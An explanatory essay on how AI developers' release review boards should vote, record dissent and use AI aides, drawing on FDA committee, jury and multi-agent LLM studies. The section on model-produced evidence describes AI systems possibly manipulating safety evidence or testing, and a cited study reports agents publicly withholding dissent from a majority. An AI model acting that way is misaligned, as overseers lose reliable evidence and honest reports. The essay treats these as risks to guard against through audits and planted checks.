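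Some members also attached their own conditions to a yes vote. In February 2005, 17 of 32 experts voted to let the painkiller Vioxx back on the market. One of the 17 wanted a lower dose, another would have allowed it only for children, and two wanted unspecified restrictions. Urfalino and Costa argue that such votes can't properly be counted with the unconditional ones, and without these four there was no majority. A review board has the same problem when one member means "release it" by yes and another means "release it to vetted customers".

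FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) sets out a procedure for simultaneous voting. Before the vote, the chair draws out everyone's concerns and settles what the question means. Nobody discusses the question during the vote. Shortly afterwards, someone reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain their votes.

Following earlier voters can be sensible for each person but bad for the committee. Suppose nine members each reach the right answer 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. The first two vote yes. The third leans towards no, but each earlier vote multiplies the odds on yes by four, and her own evidence divides them by four only once. Yes is still four times as likely as no, so she votes yes. Everyone after her also votes yes, whatever they privately think, and the committee reports a 9–0 vote that reflects only two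 people's judgement.

If every member reasons this way, and goes with their own view when the odds are even, the committee gets about 6% of questions wrong, compared with about 2% if members vote at once and the majority wins. The less accurate procedure also looks more convincing, because its votes are unanimous 68% of the time instead of 13%.

Real committee members talk before they vote, and not all of them copy earlier votes. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how many do, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. That comparison alone doesn't prove copying, because the simultaneous votes came later and the later drugs might have been more debatable. So they built a model in which each member has some private evidence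 and a personal standard of proof, and may take earlier votes into account. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when nobody can copy.

By their estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes change a member's vote only if they point the other way and the member's own evidence is fairly weak. On a committee of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question, which is enough to hide a lone dissenter.

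Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% versus 38%). An AI developer that invites an outside virologist to a single review should therefore be especially careful not to let her vote last.

### How the ballot changes the discussion

Simultaneous voting may start to affect a group before anyone votes. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, covers 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. Unanimous votes also became less common in this study after the switch to simultaneous voting, falling from 45% to 32% with adjustment for differences in the products and committees.

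Chan and Markou also measured how broad each discussion was. Their software placed every word on a map where words with similar meanings lie close together, and they calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. The spread grew after 2007, and this accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes. Members also shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another (9.9% of questions, up from 8.0%). Chan and Markou's explanation is that people who expect to hear their colleagues' reasons during the vote have less need to ask for them beforehand.

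The measure is crude, since a long digression about parking would also spread the words more widely. The more important question is whether the advice improved, and there the results are encouraging but thin:

| Drugs that the committee recommended and the FDA approved | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn for safety or lack of effect | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
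| Approved without the FDA's most serious warning, but received it later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Approved with that warning, which the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs, as they recommended 72% of them after the switch and 67% before. But the newer drugs had had less time for problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for that, only the difference in new warnings was statistically significant, and it came from 20 drugs. All the committees switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest at around the same time. The results held up in an analysis limited to the three years on either side of the switch, which is slightly reassuring.

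Simultaneous voting doesn't remove all influence from the earlier discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted simultaneously. The seating plan set the speaking order. The study included only split votes, so it can't show how often a whole panel followed its first speakers. A chair can address the effect of speaking order by changing who speaks first on each question.

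A board can adopt the FDA's procedure in an afternoon. Members type their votes, and nobody sees any of them until all are in.

### How many objections should stop a release

A board also needs a rule for turning votes into a recommendation, and researchers have studied such rules most closely in juries. For *Inside the Jury*, Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve people, who needed either twelve, ten or eight votes to reach a verdict. The rule made little difference to the pattern of verdicts, but juries that required unanimity talked for longer, went over more of the evidence and heard more from members of small factions. The other juries tended to stop soon after they had enough votes.

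The same researchers noticed that some juries voted early and then argued for their sides, while others worked through the evidence and voted late. The evidence-first juries were more thorough. Since the juries chose their own style, more careful people may have preferred to start with the evidence. However, the hidden-profile experiment described earlier, which assigned some groups to exchange facts before preferences, also supports starting with the evidence.

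An early vote is also hard to reverse. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 real criminal juries for *The American Jury* (1966) and found that the side that began with a majority won about nine times in ten, though the first majority may often have been right.

Laboratory experiments suggest that requiring unanimity can lead people to vote against their own evidence. If a group can convict only unanimously, one member's vote matters only when everybody else has voted to convict. A member with weak evidence of innocence may then reason that the others must have seen evidence of guilt, and vote guilty. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this with students who each saw one clue and then voted without discussion, and more than a third of those with an "innocent" clue voted guilty. When Goeree and Yariv (2011) let people talk before voting, participants mostly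 shared their clues honestly, and the choice of voting rule made much less difference. This suggests that the problem is a greater concern for a board that votes by email than for one that has discussed the case properly.

A jury must agree to convict or acquit, and if it can't, there may be another trial. If a review board can't agree, the company still either releases the model or doesn't. A rule that the board decides by consensus is therefore incomplete unless it also states what happens when the board can't agree.

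Suppose seven members judge independently, and each would object to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

| Objections that stop a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 52% |
| Two | 1.9% | 15% |
| Three | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Four (a majority) | 29% | 0.3% |

If the board had to agree unanimously to delay, it would release 97% of the dangerous models. Majority rule makes sense when releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one are about equally bad, which they aren't here. Letting any single member stop a release would hold up half of the safe models, and colleagues with a launch date would put heavy pressure on a lone objector. Requiring two objections gives up very little protection in this example and means that nobody has to block a release alone.

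The table's figures are calculated for independent judgements, which members who have read the same report won't make. If all seven made identical judgements, the board would release 40% of dangerous models under every rule.

### Who can overrule whom

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide, and the vote or discussion is advisory. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part, so that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its review. A committee of the board of directors can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

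The board can only reverse decisions it hears about. The framework gives its committee "visibility into processes", but the decision rules don't require leadership to tell the board that it has overruled or bypassed the group. The board must also hear in time, because a company can switch off a model that it serves from its own computers but can't take back instructions that the model has already given someone.

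At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide on any plans that depend on it. They must include the internal feedback when they pass the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a good rule because the directors can read the objections for themselves. The procedure doesn't cover what happens if the two executives disagree.

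Anthropic's directors and trustees normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But Anthropic needs explicit approval from both the board and the Trust when the decision rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. A stricter check is sensible here because almost any developer in a race can make that argument.

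The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies. The panel gave OpenAI's safety framework a C+ and Anthropic's a B−, the highest grade. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives, and it criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over release decisions.

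There are good arguments for letting one person decide. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If ten people vote for a release that goes wrong, each can blame the others, but a chief executive who approved it alone can't. One person can also act within minutes. At OpenAI, a binding veto for the advisory group would in practice belong to its chair, whom leadership appoints.

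But these arguments support having one person decide, not letting that person decide without hearing the advice. Speed matters mainly for stopping things. If a model is attacking another company's servers, nobody should wait for a committee, and little harm is done if leadership pauses a model without consulting anyone. A release can nearly always wait a day. OpenAI could keep its single decider and still rule out releases that the group hasn't reviewed, but its framework doesn't distinguish releases from pauses.

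Advisers without a veto can still have a good deal of influence, as the FDA's advisory committees do. Chan and Markou report that the agency followed its committees' majority recommendations in 82% of cases and their unanimous ones in 97%. False unanimity is therefore dangerous, because the decision-maker reasonably takes a unanimous recommendation as a stronger signal.

In November 2020, ten of eleven members of an FDA advisory committee voted against treating a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as good evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway the following June, and three committee members resigned. The public knew what the experts had said, and the FDA had to defend its reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's leadership has ever rejected the advisory group's advice, or how often.

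### Putting the disagreement in writing

A vote count is more informative than "the group recommends release", but "five to two" is still of little use to a chief executive without the dissenters' reasons, which a written minority opinion gives. US Supreme Court justices who lose a vote can publish a full argument against the ruling, and later courts sometimes adopt it.

Half a page would be enough for a written dissent on a review board. It could state which fact or inference the writer thinks the majority has wrong, what the writer expects to happen, and what evidence would change the writer's mind. For example, "The red team attacked only in English, and I expect at least 10 of 100 attacks in Hindi to succeed" gives the company a test to run before release and a prediction to check afterwards, which "I'm not comfortable with the filter" does not. The members who lost the vote should write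 the dissent themselves, because a chair who summarises it will probably soften it unintentionally. The decider should then have to answer it in writing.

Recording minority opinions takes very little effort, although direct tests of whether it improves decisions seem to be lacking. Unlike a bare vote, it also gives members a reason to state their objections precisely. Anthropic requires something similar of the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must say which key claims they disagree with and why, in a report that Anthropic will ask them to publish. They may also include concerns about how the company treated them during the review.

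Attaching names to votes can distort how people vote. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, a theoretical paper that uses the FDA's committees as an example, argues that because one vote seldom decides the outcome in a large group, members who care about having personally voted the right way may become too cautious. A reviewer might vote for delay every time, since people are seldom blamed when no disaster happens. The FDA nevertheless rejected secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion, and a board also needs to know this when only one member understands the biology. A reasonable arrangement is to keep votes hidden until everyone has voted, then show the names to the decider and the directors but not to the whole company.

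### After the decision

Staff who still disagree can first complain internally. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate them. At Anthropic, staff can report possible violations anonymously and can choose a recipient who doesn't work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. They must also be able to send complaints about the officer to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting.

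These channels mostly deal with broken rules. They are a poor fit for a reviewer who thinks the company followed every step and still reached a reckless conclusion. A written minority opinion sent to the directors lets the reviewer raise that concern, which is another reason to have one.

The law protects some people who go further. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has forbidden developers to retaliate against employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients. It's also unclear whether it covers someone who complains that the board put a risk at 1%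 when 5% would have been more honest. The European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025.

Contracts can matter as much as statutes. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic now promises that no such clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute says Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

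The remaining option is to resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left and published a letter about how hard it is to let values govern what one does. The same month, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in the *New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

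Resigning draws attention to a problem, but it usually gives reviewers little they can act on, because people who leave still owe their employer confidentiality and tend to write in general terms. It also removes the person from the next review. If a board splits five to two and the two resign, the next vote may well be five to nothing, and the chief executive will see more agreement about a model that is probably more dangerous than the last. A developer can limit the damage by having a director interview anyone who leaves a review board, and by giving their successors the objections they wrote while serving.

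## AI models as members or aides of a review group

A developer can also use AI models in its reviews. A model can read every test log before a meeting and, unlike an employee, doesn't risk a promotion by objecting. It could be a member of the group, with its own evidence and a vote, or it could help the human members, for instance by summarising, arguing against the option they favour or listing hazards. Researchers have tried most of these roles in experiments, but not in a real release review.

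### When AI agents hold different facts

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether groups of AI agents pool what they know. An agent is one running copy of a model with its own instructions and facts. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from earlier experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept one of these only if GPT-4.1 agents answered it correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

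In one task, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate to East Town, West City or North Hill. They all know that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the second that a fire has blocked the truck. The third knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the fourth that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these four facts rule out East Town and West City, which leaves North Hill, where there is a driveway as well as the trails.

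Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes. People got 12.5% of the answers right before the discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while those who had all the facts from the start got 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 agents got 0.8% right before discussion, 23.3% afterwards, and 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start. Discussion therefore helped people and agents by similar amounts, but both still scored well below those who had all the facts.

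Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents answered correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, but scored 31 points lower than a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably make better groups.

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks:

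| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure nearly solved the problem, which means the agents could use the facts once somebody had stated them. Faulmüller's experiment showed that people who have already formed a preference find this harder. Instructing the agents to share all information worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three tasks that people had also tried.

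In the exchange-then-decide procedure, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two facts that matter to the decision and giving one reason why the currently favoured option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. Nobody tells the agents that they hold different facts. A human board could copy this procedure in an hour, although Li and colleagues tested it only on AI agents.

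Longer discussions did not help much. GPT-4.1 groups scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The gain from discussion also fell as groups grew, from 35 points with three agents to less than one point with seven. But the groups of five or more worked on newly written tasks, with only five tasks for each group size, and larger groups had more separate facts to collect.

Adding one agent instructed to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that a dissenter disrupts a group that already coordinates well. But these figures come from only three tasks. Without a dissenter, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% on those three, 17.3% on the 18 tasks in the table and 55.0% on all 65. Because scores vary this much with the choice of tasks, a developer can't use the experiment to decide how many dissenters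 to add.

### Newer models

The original HiddenBench results cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. But the problem persists in at least one newer model. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on HiddenBench, including the 2026 model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. That model solved 95.4% of the tasks when working alone with all the facts, but groups of its agents that simply took turns speaking solved 43.1%.

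Babu and colleagues then used a controller program to steer the discussion. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller uses these reports to measure how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree. It also checks whether the last message added anything new, then picks one of four prompts. For example, if the group is confident but has heard little evidence, the controller asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion has become repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

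With simple fixed rules for choosing the prompt, steered groups averaged 83% across the 12 models, compared with 26% for groups that took turns. The comparison isn't quite fair because the steered groups probably faced only 45 of the 65 tasks. Their scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the other scores fit 65 tasks. But even if those 45 included every task that the turn-taking groups solved, the turn-taking groups would have scored only about 38% on them.

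The system also tries every prompt and compares the results before choosing one, which no human chair can do, but a chair could follow the same rules. Removing the request to an agent that had said little did more damage than removing any of the other three prompts.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents go along with a majority, using nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each round, an agent publicly recommended an option and could reveal one of its private facts. It was then asked separately for an answer that no other agent would see. An agent was counted as withholding dissent if its previous private answer differed from the majority's but it publicly gave the majority's answer. The paper does not claim that the private answer is what a model really believes.

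Suppose that nearly everyone in a group is wrong and a few agents are right. Each right agent faces a wrong majority. With probability c it withholds its dissent, and it then adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. Otherwise it states its view, and open disagreement adds γ right agents, on balance, for each one that speaks. In each round the number of right agents is therefore multiplied by:

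1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The right minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when (1 − c)γ is larger than ca. Rearranging gives the highest rate of withholding at which the group can still recover:

critical withholding rate = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate is about 55%. On HiddenBench and two of the three other benchmarks, discussion helped less in groups whose withholding was further above their own critical rate, as the formula predicts. An instruction to answer honestly, which included the line "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", reduced withholding, while an instruction to value cohesion increased it.

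Models that reason at length before answering withheld less information but gained less from discussion, because their private answers tended to move with the majority's. They also mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. A developer should therefore not choose an AI reviewer only by how well it performs alone.

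Real reviews also require finding the important facts in long documents. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on tasks built from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. Dividing the key facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. When the team members had to find their facts in source documents, the rate fell another 19.9 points.

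In one of their smaller experiments, Park and colleagues had one agent chair the discussion of 59 finance problems by asking the others specific questions. This did worse than letting everyone speak in turn, and the gap was wider when one member held nearly all the key facts, apparently because a narrow question drew out only some of them. In a second smaller experiment, they replaced the chair's question with "It is your turn to contribute", and the gap was no longer wider in those cases.

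On 44 tax problems, some team members had long documents to read but held none of the key facts. Teams succeeded 21.2% of the time when the final decision-maker saw everyone's messages, and 68.9% when the researchers deleted those members' messages. A review board may be worse off if it adds an AI reviewer that reads ten thousand pages but has nothing decisive to report.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show why group members should share facts as well as probabilities. In their example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. Any average of the two estimates is still 50%, but sharing the two connector types settles the question. In their experiment with small models,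 agents reached the right answer in 44 of 60 cases by combining probabilities and in all 60 by sharing the facts.

The argument is mathematical, so it holds for people too. One reviewer may know which version of a model the testers used, and another may know which version the company will release. A Delphi panel that feeds back a median without reasons could miss a mismatch between the two. Numerical estimates alone are enough only when each person's evidence bears on the question separately, as when three sensors measure the same machine, and when the organiser corrects for evidence they share.

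### Helping human groups talk

The best result so far for an AI aide comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In a hidden-profile task, 138 groups of three people chose among three job candidates by text chat. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 read the conversation after each message and rated, from 0 to 100, how useful it would be to summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It intervened if the highest rating was above 70. It was not told which candidate was best.

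The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate was 32.6% without the model's help and 56.5% with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Every assisted group had all three kinds of help available, so the experiment can't show which of them worked.

The assisted groups did not send more messages, and a few members dominated the conversation as much as before. Even with help, groups left out most of the facts that only one member knew. Of the six such facts about the best candidate, groups without help mentioned 1.7 on average. Groups that the model addressed together mentioned 2.3, and groups whose members it wrote to privately mentioned 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance.

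The clearest change was that members expressed agreement about 60% more often, and unanimous votes became much more common. Because a group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, some of the gain may come from getting them to agree. That would be a doubtful benefit on a review board, where remaining disagreement is often worth reporting to the executive who decides.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that groups shared more information with GPT-4o as a facilitator, but it had no significant effect on their decisions. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups that each had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, some had a person, some saw one message asking them to share what they knew, and the rest had no help. GPT-4o wrote to its group every 90 seconds, kept track of pros and cons,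 and tried to hear from everybody. It got the least active members to take part more. The human facilitator had no significant effect on the final choice either.

GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o. It also spoke when it judged that speaking would help, rather than on a timer, and it argued against an emerging favourite. Any of these differences might explain the better result, as might the smaller groups or the different task.

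An AI critic may also make it easier for a junior person to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior, made decisions with and without a model playing devil's advocate. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". This fits Asch's finding that one ally makes it much easier to resist a majority. The effect on the decisions was subtle, and another junior member thought the extra effort was not worthwhile if the outcome stayed the same.

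A model told to argue a position, like any appointed critic, is most useful for raising points that members can check. It can also search the logs for such points before the meeting.

### Hazard lists from a model

Language models can generate almost any number of ideas, but the ideas resemble one another. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) asked a model for AI research ideas, and experts rated the best of them as more novel than ideas from human researchers. But only about 200 of the 4,000 raw ideas on a topic were not near-duplicates. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which ChatGPT had improved people's individual ideas, and found that the ideas were less varied as a set in 37 of 45 comparisons. Nine people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

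This matters more for hazards than for toys, because a hazard list needs to cover as many hazards as possible. The earlier calculation had 20 obvious hazards and 20 obscure ones, of which six people working separately would find about 22. Suppose that a model lists each obvious hazard 90% of the time and each obscure one 2% of the time. One run finds about 18 hazards and ten runs find about 24, mostly obvious ones. Together, the ten runs and the six people find about 28, provided that the people write their lists before seeing the model's, so that it doesn't steer them.

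Comparing two runs of the same model would also be a bad way to estimate how many hazards remain, because both runs tend to miss the same ones. In this example, each run lists about 18 hazards and the two share about 16, which gives an estimated total of 18 × 18 ÷ 16, or about 20, when the true total is 40.

Evidence on hazard analysis itself is sparse and comes from early models. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) asked product safety professionals to judge ChatGPT's work on six consumer products. It was better at brainstorming ways a product could fail than at the rest of the assessment, but the professionals found errors and thought its advice too generic. Qi and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT for a formal hazard analysis of an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. They found it unreliable without human help, but able to outperform human experts when the division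 of work was carefully designed.

Current models would surely do better on both tasks. It is less certain that they would be more varied, and nobody seems to have measured this for hazards in AI models. A developer could include AI models in the planted-fault test suggested earlier and count the faults that only the models find.

### Several reviewers, one set of errors

Copies of one AI model are trained on the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote from a panel of twenty copies is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer could run such a panel for a few dollars, but adding more copies soon stops reducing the error, just as adding more people does when they have all read the same risk assessment.

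Using models from different companies only partly protects a review group against shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

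A model may be biased when it reviews its own work or that of a closely related model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models tend to rate their own text more highly than other text, and that this preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. If a company's model drafts the risk report, a copy of that model is a poor choice to check the report's argument.

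A panel's errors are easier to find in its track record than to predict. A developer could keep a set of old safety arguments with known flaws, have each AI reviewer look for them, and note which flaws all the models miss. Human reviewers could then focus on those kinds of flaws.

### Evidence that a model produced

AI models also write test software, run evaluations, grade the answers and summarise the results. By the time a report reaches a review board, a model may have handled much of the evidence in it, including evidence about itself or its successor.

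In its scaling policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of later systems and the evidence used to assess their safety. It recommends that companies across the industry whose models can automate AI research meet "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully analyze whether manipulation has made much of the key evidence suspect. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will meet the standard itself for misaligned AI, since AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

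Manipulation is the worst case, but ordinary mistakes cause a similar problem. If a grading model systematically misjudges one kind of dangerous answer, every reviewer who relies on its scores will make the same error. Discussion can't correct it, because nobody in the group knows that the model misjudged those answers.

Random checks are much more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose a model summarizes 200 tests and three of the summaries are misleading. A person who compares 20 randomly chosen summaries with the raw logs has only a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. Checking 100 raises the chance to 88%. It makes more sense to start by checking the results that would change the decision if they were wrong, which are often few, and to use any remaining time for random checks.

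The board needs to know where each fact came from. When members submit facts before a meeting, each entry could state which person or AI model produced it and whether a person has checked the original record. A claim that a filter stopped 96% of attacks deserves less trust if one model wrote the attacks, another judged whether they worked, and nobody read the transcripts.

Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. Logs are most useful if the models they record can't edit them. The search has the same weakness as any other AI-produced evidence, so somebody should regularly plant a few suspicious entries and check whether the search finds them.

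## A review procedure worked through on one release decision

A developer could combine these findings into one procedure for a release review. The case below shows how it might run. The company, the model and all the numbers are fictional.

Four reviewers must recommend whether to release a new model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers, or delay it. They are a biologist who runs capability tests, a red-teamer, an engineer responsible for monitoring, and a researcher from the training team. A facilitator with no vote and no stake in the launch runs the review, and an executive makes the decision.

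All four have read a report that gives three reasons for release. The model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. It solved 41 of the 100 tasks in a biology test, and the company's threshold is 60. The same safeguards also worked on the company's last two models. Each reviewer knows one more fact that the others don't:

- The biologist knows that somebody stopped the biology test after 70 tasks to free up computers, and that the software counted the other 30 as failures.
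- The red-teamer found a jailbreak that worked three times out of three, but the exercise had already closed and nobody logged it.
- The monitoring engineer knows that the monitoring software can't read conversations in a browser extension that will launch with the model.
- The training researcher knows that the latest training mostly improved the model's ability to work out why an experiment failed. The biology test skips that step.

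Each fact looks minor on its own. At the same rate, the model would have solved about 59 of 100 tasks (41 ÷ 70 × 100), so the biologist can still call it below the threshold. The training researcher believes the score is 41 and doubts that one skipped step could have lowered it by 19 tasks. But someone who knew both facts couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

### Nine steps and nearly 18 hours of work

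| Step | Who does it, and for how long | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate hazard lists | Each reviewer alone, 20 min | Four lists | Tested |
| 2. Merging | Facilitator and a colleague, 45 min | One list in the original wordings | Inferred |
| 3. Written facts | Each reviewer, 40 min; facilitator, 30 min | Fact sheet with records attached | Inferred |
| 4. First private estimates | Each reviewer, 30 min, including reading the sheet | Four estimates with ranges | Tested |
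| 5. Discussion, new facts first | Everyone, 40 min | Corrected fact sheet | Tested |
| 6. Premortem | Everyone, 20 min, then a 10-min break | Ways the release could go wrong | Tested, but not at this point in a review |
| 7. Second private estimates | Each reviewer, 10 min | Four revised estimates | Tested |
| 8. Simultaneous vote with reasons | Everyone, 25 min | Votes and reasons | Inferred |
| 9. Record of dissent | Each dissenter, 20 min; executive, 30 min | Minority opinion and a written answer | Untested |

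"Tested" means experimenters have compared people who took the step with people who didn't, on some other kind of problem. "Inferred" means related studies support the step. Nobody seems to have tested any of the steps on real AI release decisions.

The nine steps are also untested as a package. The closest evidence comes from Donovan's master's thesis, *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, in which 44 groups of four students took charge of a fictional Hollywood studio. Some groups received a package of techniques Donovan had assembled from earlier research. They shared more of the facts that only one member held and made significantly better decisions than the other groups.

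Each of the four reviewers spends three and a quarter hours on the procedure, including an hour and three-quarters in the meeting. The combined time is nearly 18 hours, which includes three hours for the facilitator and the time of the colleague who helps with merging, one dissenter and the executive. An unprepared meeting of the same length would take the four reviewers a combined seven hours.

Some of these times come from published protocols. NIATx's *Nominal Group Technique Instructions* (2025) allow 5 to 15 minutes of silent writing for a group of five to ten. McMillan and colleagues cite studies that allowed up to 20 minutes for the writing, up to 30 for reading out the ideas, up to 30 for clarifying them, and about 10 for the vote. The times for merging, the fact sheet and the record of dissent are guesses.

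### From hazard lists to a fact sheet

On Monday morning, the reviewers separately write down how the model could cause serious harm. Their lists have 9, 7, 11 and 8 entries. Twelve of the 35 entries are duplicates, which leaves 23 hazards.

Deciding which entries are duplicates is hard. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the lists from two workshops on the risks at a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. Two researchers independently matched the lists, and their agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then added a category for partial matches, such as one workshop's "Unaware of patient transport needs" and the other's broader entry about patients' special requirements. The facilitator and colleague should keep both entries in cases like this, because merging them might lose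 a hazard and an extra line does no harm.

The reviewers then go through the merged list and write down what they know about each hazard, especially anything that isn't in the report, and attach the log or test record. The red-teamer reads an entry about jailbreaks spreading online and remembers the one that nobody logged. The facilitator lists each fact once on one sheet and marks those that only one person submitted.

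Two studies support marking the unshared facts. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, had groups of three choose between two cholesterol drugs. Groups whose sheets marked the unshared facts chose the better drug more often than groups with unmarked sheets or no sheets. *Group interaction and group decision-making*, a thesis with a similar drug exercise, also found that marking the unshared facts led to better decisions. In both studies, though, the experimenters wrote the sheets. Reviewers have to recognise for themselves which of their facts matter, which is why the table uses the word "inferred".

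If each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of mentioning their warning in an ordinary meeting, and a written request raises this to 0.9, the difference is large:

| | Chance of 0.3 each | Chance of 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|
| All four warnings come out | 0.8% (0.3⁴) | 66% (0.9⁴) |
| At least three come out | 8% | 95% |
| Average number that come out | 1.2 | 3.6 |

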